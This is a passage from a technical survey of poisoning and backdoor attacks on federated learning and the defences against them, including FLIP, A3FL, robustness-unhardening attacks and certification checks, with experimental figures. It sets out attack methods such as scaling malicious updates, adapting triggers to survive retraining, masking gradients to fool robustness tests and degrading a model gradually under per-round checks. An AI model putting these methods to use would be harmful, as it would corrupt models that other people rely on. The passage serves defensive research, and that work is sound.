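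Now suppose the honest clients know the trigger. They stamp it on some of their own images of class −1 and keep the correct label, which pulls $w$ down. Let the other features give each of these images a margin of $m$, so that the margin with the trigger is $m - sw$. If every client takes one gradient step before the server averages, the two pulls add up, and $w$ stops moving when

$$\frac{h}{1+e^{\,m-sw}} = \frac{q}{1+e^{\,sw-m}}, \quad\text{which means}\quad m - sw = \ln\frac{h}{q}$$

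Here $h$ is the number of correctly labelled stamped images in a round and $q$ is the number of poisoned ones. The model classifies triggered images correctly if $h$ is larger than $q$. With five correctly labelled stamped images for every poisoned one, the margin is 1.6 and the model gives the correct class a probability of 83%.

Generic perturbations are far weaker against a visible trigger because they move the feature by only $\varepsilon$. With $m = 3$, $s = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, honest clients would need more than 300 perturbed images per poisoned image to reach a tie. If the trigger is as faint as the perturbation ($s = \varepsilon$), one perturbed image per poisoned image is enough. This agrees with the results on pooled data, where small changes to pixel values worked better against faint blended triggers than against patches.

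The attacker can increase its influence by scaling up its update. In this model, multiplying the update by ten has the same effect as using ten times as many poisoned images. An attacker that takes part in only one round is weaker, because $q$ drops to zero afterward while the honest clients keep reducing $w$.

A neural network is more complicated, and ordinary training on clean data can gradually overwrite a backdoor without targeting it. But the calculation does show that honest clients need many correctly labelled samples that resemble the trigger. Their only source of information about the trigger is the poisoned model the server sends them at the start of each round, which they can search for patterns that change its predictions.

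### Defences that change the labels or the loss

Some defences called adversarial training do not perturb inputs. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Defending poisoning attacks in federated learning via adversarial training method*, used pivotal training to protect a global model from label flipping. Pivotal training usually sets a classifier against a second network, which is trained to infer some unwanted variable from the classifier's outputs. The classifier learns to give outputs from which the second network cannot infer that variable. The method is attractive for federated learning because it changes only the training objective and the loss functions, so it needs no complicated accuracy checks on the updates.

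In *Label noise analysis meets adversarial training*, Hallaji, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2023) treated poisoning as a problem of wrong labels. They used a generative adversarial scheme, in which models compete during training, to produce artificial label errors that resemble label flipping and backdoors. Clients add these errors to their local training, which the paper compares to vaccination, and use classifiers designed to learn from partly wrong labels.

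Work on label noise usually distinguishes random errors, errors that depend on the true class, and errors that depend on the input. A client that relabels every 7 as a 1 produces errors of the second type. A backdoor is closer to the third, since the label is wrong only when the input contains the trigger.

Hallaji and colleagues tested the scheme on intrusion detection in two networks of connected devices and found it effective. It is not obvious why it works. Learning to tolerate wrong labels helps a client whose own labels are wrong, but an honest client's labels are mostly right, and a poisoning client has no reason to use the scheme. Any protection therefore has to come from honest updates that counteract the poisoned ones after averaging.

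The abstracts of both papers describe the defences as effective but don't give a success rate or the share of malicious clients, so they don't show how large the benefit is. Granziol points out that earlier work on adversarial training against poisoning, including that of Hallaji and colleagues, measures robustness by test accuracy. Test accuracy is a reasonable measure for untargeted label flipping, but a backdoor can leave it unchanged.

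A defence's success against label flipping is also weak evidence that it protects against backdoors. In the *SoK* benchmark, Zhang and colleagues averaged attack success over all the defences they tested. On CIFAR-10, targeted label flipping succeeded 9.1% of the time, while a standard patch backdoor succeeded 74.2% of the time.

### Training against reconstructed triggers

*FLIP* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) reports the most informative test. Honest clients search the global model for likely triggers, train against them and send their updates as usual. The server averages all updates without trying to tell honest clients from malicious ones.

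#### How clients find a trigger

A client looks for a small pattern that makes the model assign its images to some other class, $t$. The pattern has two parts, a mask $m$, which determines how strongly each pixel changes, and the new pixel values $\delta$. The client solves

$$\min_{m,\,\delta}\; L\big(\theta,\;(1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\delta,\; t\big) + \alpha\,\|m\|_1$$

The first term is small when the model classifies the stamped image as class $t$. The second penalises large masks, with $\alpha$ setting the strength. FLIP searches for patterns that work on many images at once, allowing big changes to pixels but favouring small areas. Patch triggers generally have these properties. An ordinary evasion attack, by contrast, may change every pixel a little and usually makes a new perturbation for each image.

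The client then stamps the pattern on clean images, keeps their correct labels and trains on both versions. With ten classes there are 90 ordered pairs of source and target class, too many to search in every round. Each client therefore starts with one universal trigger per target class and uses the results to select the pairs that seem most worth hardening. If it has more than five images of each class in a pair, it trains in both directions. Otherwise it trains only from the class with enough images, which lets the method run on uneven data.

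At inference, FLIP also rejects any input whose highest class probability is below a threshold, which was 0.3 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 0.4 for CIFAR-10. The experiments used this rejection step only against continuous attacks.

#### What the proof guarantees

The FLIP paper analyses one honest client and one malicious client, both training a linear model. After one round, the difference that the defence makes to the global weights is

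$$\Delta W = \eta\sum_{j}\tilde{x}_j^{\top}\big(y_j - p(\tilde{x}_j)\big)$$

where $\tilde{x}_j$ is an honest image with the reconstructed trigger, $y_j$ its correct label, $p$ the model's predicted probabilities and $\eta$ the learning rate. The malicious update does not appear, because it is the same with and without the defence and cancels out. This is the asymmetry in its simplest form, since the honest client adds a correction and the poison stays where it was. The cancellation holds for a single round, however. In later rounds the attacker starts from a different model and can respond.

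From this, Zhang and colleagues derive bounds on how much the loss changes. For a triggered input $x$ and the attacker's label $a$, the loss rises by at least

$$\min_t\,(x\,\Delta W)_t - (x\,\Delta W)_a$$

They prove that this quantity is at least zero if the reconstructed trigger is close enough to the real one in every pixel. But the smallest change in any class score can never exceed the change in the attacker's class, so the bound can never be above zero. The theorem therefore guarantees that the defence does not reduce the loss on triggered inputs, but it gives no figure for the fall in attack success. Honest clients also cannot check whether the reconstructed trigger is close enough, because they do not know the real one.

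#### Results with four attackers in ten

The main experiments had 100 clients. Each round included ten of them, four malicious and six honest, whose data had an uneven mix of classes. The attackers stamped a fixed pattern on 20 of every 64 training images for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and on five of every 64 for CIFAR-10. They began attacking only after the global model had converged.

In the single-shot version, each attacker took part in one round. Without a defence, the backdoor succeeded 80% to 97% of the time, depending on the dataset. FLIP reduced this to 0.1% on MNIST, 3.2% on Fashion-MNIST and 7.8% on CIFAR-10. The trimmed mean did about as well, at 0.4%, 5.4% and 5.8%, and kept higher clean accuracy on all three datasets.

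In the continuous version, the four attackers took part in every round. The table gives clean accuracy followed by attack success rate (ASR).

| Dataset | Plain averaging | Krum | FLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7% / 100% | 97.6% / 0.1% | 96.6% / 1.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 80.4% / 100% | 73.2% / 20.0% | 73.0% / 17.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.8% / 84.7% | 40.3% / 18.8% | 71.3% / 22.9% |

The trimmed mean failed in this setting, with attack success rates between 92% and 100%, and so did most of the other aggregation rules. The paper concludes that all existing defences fail against continuous attacks, but its own figures for Krum contradict this on two of the three datasets. FLIP's clear advantage is on CIFAR-10, where Krum stopped most of the attacks but ruined the model. Small differences in the table mean little. In a separate comparison, also on CIFAR-10 under continuous attack, the attack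 success rate was 17.3% with FLIP and 22.9% with MultiKrum.

FLIP also worked when half of the clients were malicious. With one honest and one malicious client training a linear model on MNIST, it reduced the continuous attack's success rate from 63.8% to 4.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.0% to 80.8%.

In further tests on MNIST, all with single-shot attacks, FLIP kept ASR below 1% for triggers up to eight times the original size. It kept ASR between 0.3% and 2.0% across data splits ranging from very uneven to fairly even. ASR was lower on the uneven splits, which is encouraging because uneven data usually makes FAT harder. But MNIST with single-shot attacks is the easiest combination in the paper, and none of these tests covers non-patch triggers, such as a reflection across the whole image.

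### Which part of the defence lowers attack success

FLIP combines adversarial training with a confidence threshold, but this report covers only adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues tested FLIP against the continuous attack with each component removed in turn. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR).

| Dataset | Neither | Threshold only | Adversarial training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
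| MNIST | 100% | 51.8% | 22.4% | 1.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 98.5% | 30.7% | 17.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.7% | 83.1% | 52.5% | 22.9% |

Adversarial training accounted for most of the reduction in attack success on the two simpler datasets. On CIFAR-10, more than half of the attacks still succeeded after adversarial training, and the reported figure of 22.9% depends heavily on the confidence threshold. The threshold alone has almost no effect on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, because a model with an intact backdoor is confident about triggered inputs. Once honest clients have trained against the trigger, the model still often picks the attacker's class but with less confidence, so the threshold catches many of these cases. The linear model behaves the same way, with probabilities near one half when honest and malicious clients have nearly equal influence.

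FLIP counts a rejected triggered input as a failed attack when it measures attack success rate (ASR), although the user gets no answer. The rejection threshold also rejects some clean inputs. Adversarial training alone lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 to 2.5 points, and adding the threshold lowered it by another 0.6 points on MNIST, 5.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 4.0 on CIFAR-10. Raising the threshold on MNIST from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced ASR to 0.9% but also reduced clean accuracy to 88.9%.

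Another experiment, with a single-shot attack on CIFAR-10, shows how much depends on finding the right trigger.

| Pattern that honest clients trained on | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 80.5% |
| Random white shapes | 77.9% | 81.7% |
| Random coloured shapes | 78.7% | 81.0% |
| Reconstructed triggers (FLIP) | 73.4% | 7.8% |
| The attacker's real trigger | 77.0% | 2.6% |

Training on arbitrary patches did not help. Training on reconstructed triggers gave most of the benefit of training on the real one, but lowered accuracy by about four points. Training on the real trigger lowered accuracy very little, so the loss comes mainly from hardening the model against patterns that no attacker is using. The method of reconstructing triggers made little difference. When the clients used a different published technique, ASR on CIFAR-10 was 8.0% in the single-shot attack and 22.4%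 in the continuous one.

These results indicate that training on estimated triggers lowered ASR. They do not rule out a contribution from generic perturbations, because random shapes are not worst-case perturbations and the experiment did not include projected gradient descent (PGD). On pooled data, searching for the worst perturbation gave much better protection than making random changes of a similar kind. A direct comparison would have honest clients run FLIP in one trial and ordinary FAT in another, against the same attackers.

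### The newest defence was tested only on evasion

Recent work on FAT has not filled this gap. Xiong and colleagues (2026) combined adversarial training with an input filter, but tested this defence only against evasion. The attacker in their tests is a client, but it does not corrupt its training data or updates.

The results against evasion are strong. With evenly mixed CIFAR-10 data, undefended models classified fewer than 1% of the perturbed images correctly. With the smaller of the two networks, plain FAT reached 78% to 84% and the new method 80% to 85%. The paper also reports an "attack success rate", but this refers to evasion too, so none of the paper's figures are evidence about poisoning.

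Xiong and colleagues left poisoning out because studies of it, they argue, assume an attacker who controls 10% to 25% of all clients, which for a popular phone keyboard could mean more than ten million users. The objection applies even more strongly to the FLIP experiments, where 40% of the clients in every round were malicious. It is weaker for a federation of ten hospitals, where one dishonest member is already 10% of the clients, and for attacks that need far fewer clients.

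### A trigger chosen to survive retraining

FLIP's main tests used a fixed trigger. Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the defence, reconstructed triggers in the same way as the honest clients and trained on them with the attacker's label. The attack success rate stayed low, at 0.6% on MNIST, 18.9% on Fashion-MNIST and 14.0% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, however, clean accuracy fell to 60.1%, 11 points lower than under the ordinary attack, which might be enough for an attacker who only wanted to damage the model.

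*A3FL* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) posed a more serious challenge by introducing an attack that adapts the trigger to the global model. The attacker simulates what would happen if the rest of the federation knew the exact trigger and trained the model to label triggered images correctly. It then chooses a trigger that works on both the current global model and the retrained one. FLIP relies on honest clients doing much the same retraining with a reconstructed trigger instead of the real one, so A3FL anticipates this defence.

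The experiments used 100 clients, of which the attacker controlled between one and 20, and ten clients took part in each round. On CIFAR-10, against a server that limited the size of each update, a single malicious client reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.75%, compared with 13.9% for the best of four earlier attacks. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.28 points under any of the defences in the paper's CIFAR-10 comparison, so users would not have noticed the attack. With five malicious clients, ASR was still above 80% a thousand rounds after they stopped poisoning, while the ASR of the earlier attacks soon fell below 50%.

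Two findings make the attack look less formidable. Dao and colleagues report that the official implementation lets triggered inputs take values from −2 to 2, although valid image inputs run from 0 to 1. When they corrected this error, the attack became significantly less effective. They also note that attackers have to coordinate to keep the trigger consistent, which adds communication.

In the A3FL paper, Zhang and colleagues varied the weight the attacker gives to the simulated retraining, including a weight of zero, which switches it off. When the defence limited update size, the attack success rate changed by no more than 0.5 points, so most of the immediate success in that test must come from fitting the trigger to the current global model. Anticipating the retraining may matter more for how long the backdoor lasts, or against stronger defences.

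The A3FL paper compares 13 defences, counting plain averaging, but does not include FLIP or any other form of adversarial training. How well adversarial training would work against A3FL is hard to predict. The attacker and the honest clients both search the same global model for a small pattern that makes it predict the wrong class, so honest clients might well find something close to the attacker's trigger. But the attacker can change the trigger between rounds, and honest clients would then be training against an old one.

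If a trigger fitted to the global model works partly as an evasion attack, ordinary FAT might weaken it too. However, a patch with large pixel changes is well outside the perturbation budget normally used in training.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Independent benchmarks could settle some of these questions, but the two large ones from 2025 barely cover adversarial training. The *SoK* benchmark tests 17 defences against 15 attacks. All the defences filter, combine or modify what the server receives, and none changes how honest clients train.

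Dao and colleagues' benchmark, BackFed, also has 17 defences. Nine are robust aggregation rules, six screen for anomalous updates, one modifies the model after aggregation and one runs on the clients. The paper gives FLIP as an example of a client-side defence, alongside two methods that do not use adversarial training. BackFed therefore has at most one defence of the kind discussed here.

In the *SoK* paper, Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for unevenly distributed data. They score defences against data poisoning by adding the share of clean accuracy that a defence preserves to the share of attacks that fail, so a perfect score is 2. The best defences scored about 1.8 on evenly mixed data and about 1.6 on uneven data. The benchmark did not include adversarial training, so these scores are not evidence against it. They do show that server-side defences work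 less well on uneven data, where FLIP reported some of its best results.

*Defending federated learning against adversarial attacks* (2026), a systematic review of research from 2023 to 2025, lists adversarial training among the main types of defence. It also names the lack of standard benchmarks and poor performance on uneven data as key obstacles.

The published figures are hard to compare because they come from different tests. In BackFed, attackers control 10% of the clients and the server selects participants at random. With 100 clients and ten per round, a round includes one attacker on average, and fewer than 1% of rounds include four or more. FLIP was tested with four in every round. It might do better under BackFed's conditions, because honest clients would outnumber attackers by nine to one on average instead of three to two. But fewer attackers might also produce a weaker backdoor,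 which could be harder for honest clients to find in the global model. They can only train against triggers they find.

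## Malicious clients that undo the robustness

A poisoning client can do broader damage than a backdoor by removing the robustness that honest clients are building, so that ordinary evasion attacks work again on any input. In experiments since 2020, minorities of clients have removed robustness this way, sometimes while clean accuracy rose. Robust aggregation stops some of these attacks, but it also weakens the model when only some honest clients train adversarially.

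### Attacks under three aggregation rules

Zizzo and colleagues ran the first tests of this kind in 2020, using their idealised set-up of 51 clients. They tested each aggregation rule against the maximum number of malicious clients it is designed to withstand: 24 for Krum and the trimmed mean, and 12 for Bulyan.

The attack used against the trimmed mean and Bulyan was a convergence attack, which tries to stop the model from learning. Honest updates differ slightly from one another. The attackers send values slightly to one side of the honest average but still within this spread, so the server treats them as more typical than honest values further out. At these limits both rules average only three values per parameter, so coordinated attackers can supply most of them.

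| Dataset and rule | Robust accuracy, no attack → attack | Clean accuracy, no attack → attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trimmed mean | 92.82% → 46.20% | 99.03% → 93.98% |
| MNIST, Bulyan | 92.71% → 79.01% | 99.06% → 96.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST, trimmed mean | 69.07% → 50.54% | 85.07% → 70.02% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Bulyan | 69.97% → 60.09% | 88.94% → 78.09% |

With the trimmed mean on MNIST, the attack halved robust accuracy but reduced clean accuracy by only five points. On Fashion-MNIST the two fell by similar amounts, which is less surprising because the attack does not specifically target robustness. The reported accuracies under attack also overstate how well the defences worked, because they are the highest values the model reached at any point in training. Robustness dropped quickly after the 46.20% peak. Zizzo and colleagues concluded that only Bulyan gave meaningful protection. But they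 tested Bulyan against half as many attackers as the trimmed mean, so the comparison does not show which rule is better against the same number.

Because Krum keeps only one update, an attacker whose update is chosen controls the entire next model. Zizzo and colleagues used this to replace the robust model with one that only looked robust. On MNIST, the replacement had a robust accuracy of 81.99% under the standard PGD test, almost the same as Krum achieved with no attacker. Its robust accuracy was 12.64% on perturbed images built on a different model, and 0.29% under a version of the attack that corrected for the disguise. On Fashion-MNIST, the three figures were 67.41%, 33.74% and 4.19%. The replacement did not work against the trimmed mean or Bulyan, because averaging changes the precise weights it depends on.

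A defender might still have noticed a problem from the drop in clean accuracy on MNIST, from 97.4% to 88.4%, which was a better warning sign than the robustness test.

### Gradient masking

The false reading of 82% came from gradient masking. If the gradient that PGD follows is zero or points the wrong way, the search fails, and the test counts the image as safe even though a harmful perturbation exists.

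The linear classifier from the background section shows how this can happen. With weights $(1,-1)$ and a budget of 0.3, it is vulnerable on the input $(0.6, 0.2)$. Now multiply both weights by 1,000. Every prediction stays the same, so the classifier is exactly as vulnerable as before. But the margin rises from 0.4 to 400, and the gradient of the logistic loss is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{400}} \approx 10^{-174}$$

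The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD starting from the original input never moves, so the classifier passes the test. Dividing the margin by 1,000 before computing the gradient gives the search a direction again, and it reaches $(0.3, 0.5)$, which fools both versions. The malicious client in the Krum experiment produced a similar effect with defensive distillation, an old defence that trains a network on another network's softened predictions and leaves it with greatly inflated scores.

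Masking can also arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read marks on ballots, trained several networks on a task so easy that they became completely confident. For one network, all 1,000 filled and empty bubbles tested gave a gradient of exactly zero at the first PGD step. The researchers traced this to rounding in 32-bit arithmetic. So a server that finds masking in a model cannot conclude that a client attacked it.

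Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six completely and the other partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not rely on it. So the problem in the Krum experiment comes from what the attacker substituted, and honest adversarial training does not normally cause it.

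Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs: an attack without access to gradients beats one that has it, random guessing finds errors that PGD misses, a much larger budget does not make attacks more successful, or an unlimited budget does not let them succeed every time. The scaled-up classifier shows the second sign, because random points within the budget fool it about 6% of the time and PGD never does. The Krum model shows the first. Transferred images fooled it 87% of the time on MNIST, compared with 18% for PGD, so a defender who ran both attacks would have known something was wrong.

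Masking can only make a model look more robust than it is, so a robust accuracy near zero is reliable even from a simple test. A high one needs further checks.

### Robustness unhardening

The Krum attack hid the missing robustness from PGD. Kim and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on unhardening, which they revised in 2025, studied attackers who make no attempt to hide it from a robustness test and only keep clean accuracy high. These attackers want parameters that solve

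$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]\le H$$

The attacker maximises the first expression, which is the worst-case loss that adversarial training minimises. The ceiling $H$ on the clean loss hides the attack in ordinary use. An accomplice can then run evasion attacks on the finished model. Unlike a backdoor, these attacks need no trigger, and the accomplice can choose at the time of the attack which wrong label the model should output.

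In the first test, one malicious client scaled up its update so that the server's averaging produced a fragile model the attacker had chosen. The table gives robust accuracy followed by clean accuracy. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and FakeNewsNet contains news articles that the model must classify as true or false.

| Dataset | No adversarial training | FAT | FAT with one attacker |
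|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.6% / 85.3% | 42.7% / 80.5% | 0.4% / 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.7% / 38.9% | 10.6% / 41.5% | 0.4% / 38.9% |
| CelebA | 0.0% / 80.1% | 51.6% / 80.9% | 0.1% / 82.2% |
| FakeNewsNet | 5.0% / 78.2% | 38.0% / 72.8% | 5.6% / 78.6% |

The attack removed all the robustness that adversarial training had added. On CIFAR-10 it also raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points, since the model no longer lost accuracy to robustness. Tao and colleagues also saw lower robustness and higher clean accuracy on pooled data, and further experiments confirmed that their poisoned model had learned more of the fragile features that evasion attacks exploit.

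This first test favoured the attacker by giving it a fragile model that a whole federation had trained without adversarial training. Kim and colleagues consider that unrealistic, so they had small groups of colluding clients retrain their own copies of the robust model until it lost its robustness. This took only a few rounds, even for groups of one to five clients out of 40. But small groups hold little data, so their models overfitted and lost clean accuracy, which would make a realistic attack easier to notice. Retraining worked poorly on FakeNewsNet, so the attackers trained a new model from scratch instead.

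Undoing the robustness took so little retraining partly because robust and fragile models are much alike. When Kim and colleagues gave the layers of both models the same inputs, most layers produced nearly identical outputs, and the differences were concentrated in a few. Replacing five of the robust CIFAR-10 model's 21 layers with those of the fragile model cut robust accuracy from 42.7% to 8.3%, although clean accuracy also fell, to 57.2%. Gradually blending all the robust model's parameters into the fragile model's lowered robustness steadily but kept clean accuracy high. An attacker can therefore shift the global model in small steps, none of which looks suspicious.

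### How robust aggregation held up

Robust aggregation stopped the single-round attack. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 42.3% with the trimmed mean and 41.6% with the median, close to the 42.7% reached with no attacker.

Gradual attacks were harder to stop. After 20 rounds, five attackers among 40 clients had reduced robust accuracy to 1.1% under a trimmed mean that dropped 5% of the values (two) from each end. If all five attackers' values lie on the same side, at least three survive this trimming. In all the CIFAR-10 tests for which Kim and colleagues give exact figures, the attackers outnumbered the values dropped from each end. These results show the effect of underestimating the number of attackers more than a flaw in trimming itself.

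A correct estimate of the number of attackers does not fully solve the problem. On CIFAR-100, with 50 clients, a trimmed mean with a 20% cut-off drops the ten highest and ten lowest values. Ten attackers still lowered robustness somewhat when they moved the model in smaller steps, because their values stayed within the normal range. Label flipping and random noise did less damage to robustness under the trimmed mean, probably because those updates stood out more.

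With median aggregation, the model lost only a little robustness until attackers made up more than half of the clients. In all of these gradual attacks, however, the server had used plain averaging until the attack began. The median therefore only had to preserve existing robustness, which is easier than building it with the median in place.

### Why the two defences conflict

Robust aggregation works well if honest updates resemble one another, but in federated learning they often do not. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a minimal example in which about half the clients hold the value 1 and the rest hold −1. The true average is close to 0, but Krum and the median each return 1 or −1.

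They found the same failure on MNIST with 20 honest clients and no attackers, when some classes were rare and clients held different classes. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9% and the median 80.4%. The models trained with the robust rules had learned only the two or three most common classes.

An attacker can make this worse without sending anything abnormal. Karimireddy and colleagues had five of 25 clients copy the updates of one honest client, which gave that client's data too much influence. On uneven data, accuracy fell to 64% with the median and 37% with Krum, while plain averaging still reached 93%. No filter can distinguish the copies from the honest original by their content.

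Adversarial training can create such differences even between clients with identical data, if only some of them have enough computing power for it. Suppose 15 of 40 clients train adversarially and each send an update that would raise a certain parameter by 1, while the other 25 leave it unchanged. Plain averaging raises the parameter by 0.375, and a trimmed mean that drops the four highest and four lowest values raises it by 0.34. The median does not raise it, so the adversarially trained updates have no effect on this parameter.

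Kim and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by comparing two arrangements. In one, all 40 clients perturbed 40% of their samples. In the other, 15 clients produced all the perturbed samples, with the total about the same on average. Concentrating the perturbed samples in fewer clients reduced the model's robustness by 14% under the trimmed mean and 20% under the median. The paper does not make clear whether these are percentage points or shares of the original robustness, which matters a lot when robust accuracy is only about 40% to begin with. Aggregation may not account for the whole loss, because Hong and colleagues found that plain averaging also spreads robustness poorly from a few clients to the rest. Still, the loss was larger under the median, the rule that had best resisted unhardening.

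Theory suggests that better filtering cannot remove the conflict. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, analysed rules whose error has a limit of the form

$$\big\|A(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar{x}_H\big\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{h}\sum_{i\in H}\big\|x_i-\bar{x}_H\big\|^2$$

Here $A$ is the server's result, $\bar{x}_H$ is the average of the $h$ honest updates, and the right-hand side is $\kappa$ times their spread. If $b$ of the $n$ clients are malicious, no rule can have a $\kappa$ below $b/(n-2b)$. This minimum is 0.17 for 5 attackers among 40 clients. For the 24 attackers among 51 clients in the experiments of Zizzo and colleagues, it is 8.

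The consequence for training is an error that more rounds cannot remove, of the order of

$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}$$

The constants $G$ and $B$ limit how much honest clients' gradients differ, with $B$ covering the part that grows with the overall gradient. Doubling $G$ quadruples the error. Ruan and colleagues proved a matching lower bound, so a better analysis cannot eliminate the error. Averaging each client's gradients over several rounds removes the error from random batches, but not the error from differences between clients. These are worst-case results about the training loss, so they do not predict how much robust accuracy a given federation would lose. They also do not cover servers that hold their own trusted data.

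One partial remedy is bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced. The server puts clients into small random groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. In the example with 15 adversarially trained updates among 40, the median of the pair averages would usually be 0.5 instead of 0, much closer to the true average of 0.375. But each attacker contaminates a whole group. Five attackers are 12.5% of 40 clients but can spoil 25% of the pairs, and with groups of four they could spoil half. Karimireddy and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy, so it is not yet known how much evasion robustness bucketing would preserve.

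### Using the median only where robustness sits

Kim and colleagues proposed a hybrid that applies the median to the five of the network's 21 layers where robust and fragile models differ most, and the trimmed mean to the rest. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 rounds of the gradual attack, with 40 clients. The attackers' step size also varied between rows.

| Attackers | Values trimmed at each end | Trimmed mean | Hybrid |
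|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.1% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 4 | 12.0% | 22.5% |
| 10 | 4 | 1.0% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 8 | 12.1% | 23.7% |

The hybrid did better in every row, but its best result is only a little over half of the 42.7% that FAT reached with no attacker. Using the median everywhere would have protected the model better against these numbers of attackers. Kim and colleagues chose the hybrid for privacy, because the median requires the server to examine individual clients' updates. They consider the trimmed mean a private alternative.

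That distinction is doubtful, because a server has to rank the clients' values for each parameter before it can trim any. Velicheti, Xia and Koyejo (2021), in *Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering*, point out that robust aggregation in general needs either individual updates or nonlinear computation, and so conflicts with cryptographic methods that reveal only a total. In their solution, which resembles bucketing, random groups of clients compute their averages securely, and the server filters only the group averages.

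The hybrid has two further weaknesses. First, Kim and colleagues found the five layers by comparing a robust model with a fragile one, so a server would need both. Second, adversarially trained updates differ most from clean ones in those layers, so if only a minority of clients trains adversarially, the median may discard their contribution where it matters.

### Certifying the model before accepting it

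The median also fails whenever attackers form a majority of the clients selected for a round, even if they are a minority overall. In *Certified Federated Adversarial Training*, Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2021) simulated 500 clients, 175 of them malicious, with five selected at random per round. With this setup, attackers hold at least three of the five places in 23% of rounds. Even with only 50 malicious clients, this would happen about once in 120 rounds.

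The attackers waited for such a round late in training and then replaced the model. One replacement used gradient masking, and the other had a backdoor whose trigger was smaller than the perturbation budget. Adversarial training on pooled data should suppress a trigger that small, but here the attackers trained the replacement themselves. On MNIST, both replacements scored higher under PGD than the honestly trained model.

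As a defence, the server certifies predictions on its own data. Certification calculates a range that contains every output the allowed perturbations could produce, rather than searching for a harmful perturbation. For the linear classifier with weights $(1,-1)$, a budget of 0.1 gives margins from 0.2 to 0.6 on the usual input. All are positive, so no perturbation within that budget can change the prediction. At a budget of 0.3, the margins run from −0.2 to 1, so the prediction cannot be certified.

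Because this calculation uses no gradients, masking cannot make it overstate robustness, and masking becomes easy to spot. Weights 1,000 times larger, for example, change the worst margin at a budget of 0.3 from −0.2 to −200. Zizzo and colleagues averaged this shortfall below zero over the certified images and used the result as a "certifiable loss".

| MNIST model | Robust accuracy (PGD, 0.25) | Certified accuracy at 0.1 | Certifiable loss at 0.1 | Certifiable loss at 0.25 |
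|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest FAT | 92.0% | 91.4% | 0.15 | 33 |
| Masked | 95.2% | 0% | 8,500 | 44,000 |
| Backdoored | 94.1% | 0% | 51 | 202 |

At a budget of 0.25, certified accuracy was zero for all three models, including the honest one. Computing the exact range for a deep network takes too long, so the server calculates a wider one, and the excess grows with the budget. The loss still distinguished the models. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy separated the backdoored model from the honest one less clearly (41% against 60% at a budget of 1/255), but the backdoored model's loss was almost nine times as high.

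The server accepts a new model only if each accuracy score is at least 90% of its value in the previous round and the certifiable loss has changed by no more than 10%. Otherwise it skips the round. An attacker could therefore slow training by sending bad updates whenever it has a majority.

Zizzo and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew exactly which images the server would certify and tried to make a masked model pass the check on those images alone. If the server checked only certified accuracy at 0.1, the attack could hide a weakness to perturbations of 0.25. When the server also checked the certifiable loss at 0.25, the attack stalled at 500 of the server's 1,000 images after 72 hours of computation. The attacker's model actually became more robust as the number of images it had to match increased. On CIFAR-10 the attack produced no working model at all. These results are encouraging,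 but they cover only one attack on small networks, and a larger network might be able to pass the check while staying vulnerable on other images.

The defence is also hard for the server to run. Certifying one complex image can take several seconds, which is why the CIFAR-10 tests used only 100 images. The server also needs labelled images that represent the clients' data, but many federations exist because nobody can collect such a set.

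An attacker could also degrade the model gradually. Since each check compares the model only with the previous round, accuracy could fall by 10% ten times, to 35% of its starting value, without triggering a rejection. Zizzo and colleagues rule this out by assuming that attackers join at random and cannot coordinate between rounds. The gradual attacks of Kim and colleagues depend on such coordination, though in a large federation the honest rounds in between would repair some of the damage.

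## Attacks made through data-deletion requests

An attacker can also train honestly and then ask the server to delete some data once the model is finished. Researchers appear to have tested federated adversarial training (FAT) against this kind of attack only once. With 90% of the training samples perturbed, the attack still succeeded 65% of the time on average. Without the defence, the rate was probably about 89%.

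### How a server removes data from a trained model

The most reliable way to remove deleted data's influence from a model is to retrain it from scratch without that data. In a federation this is slow and involves many clients. Su and Li (2023), in *Asynchronous Federated Unlearning*, point out that a client's data has already affected many other clients by the time it requests a deletion, because the server has combined everyone's updates over many rounds. Their method, KNOT, limits this spread by dividing clients into clusters and aggregating updates only within each cluster. Only the clients in the requesting client's cluster then need to retrain.

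FedEraser approximates the result of retraining. According to *Badfu* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), clients periodically store their updates during training. When one client requests a deletion, the remaining clients adjust the stored updates to approximate how training would have gone without the deleted contribution. This is faster than retraining, but some influence of the deleted data may remain.

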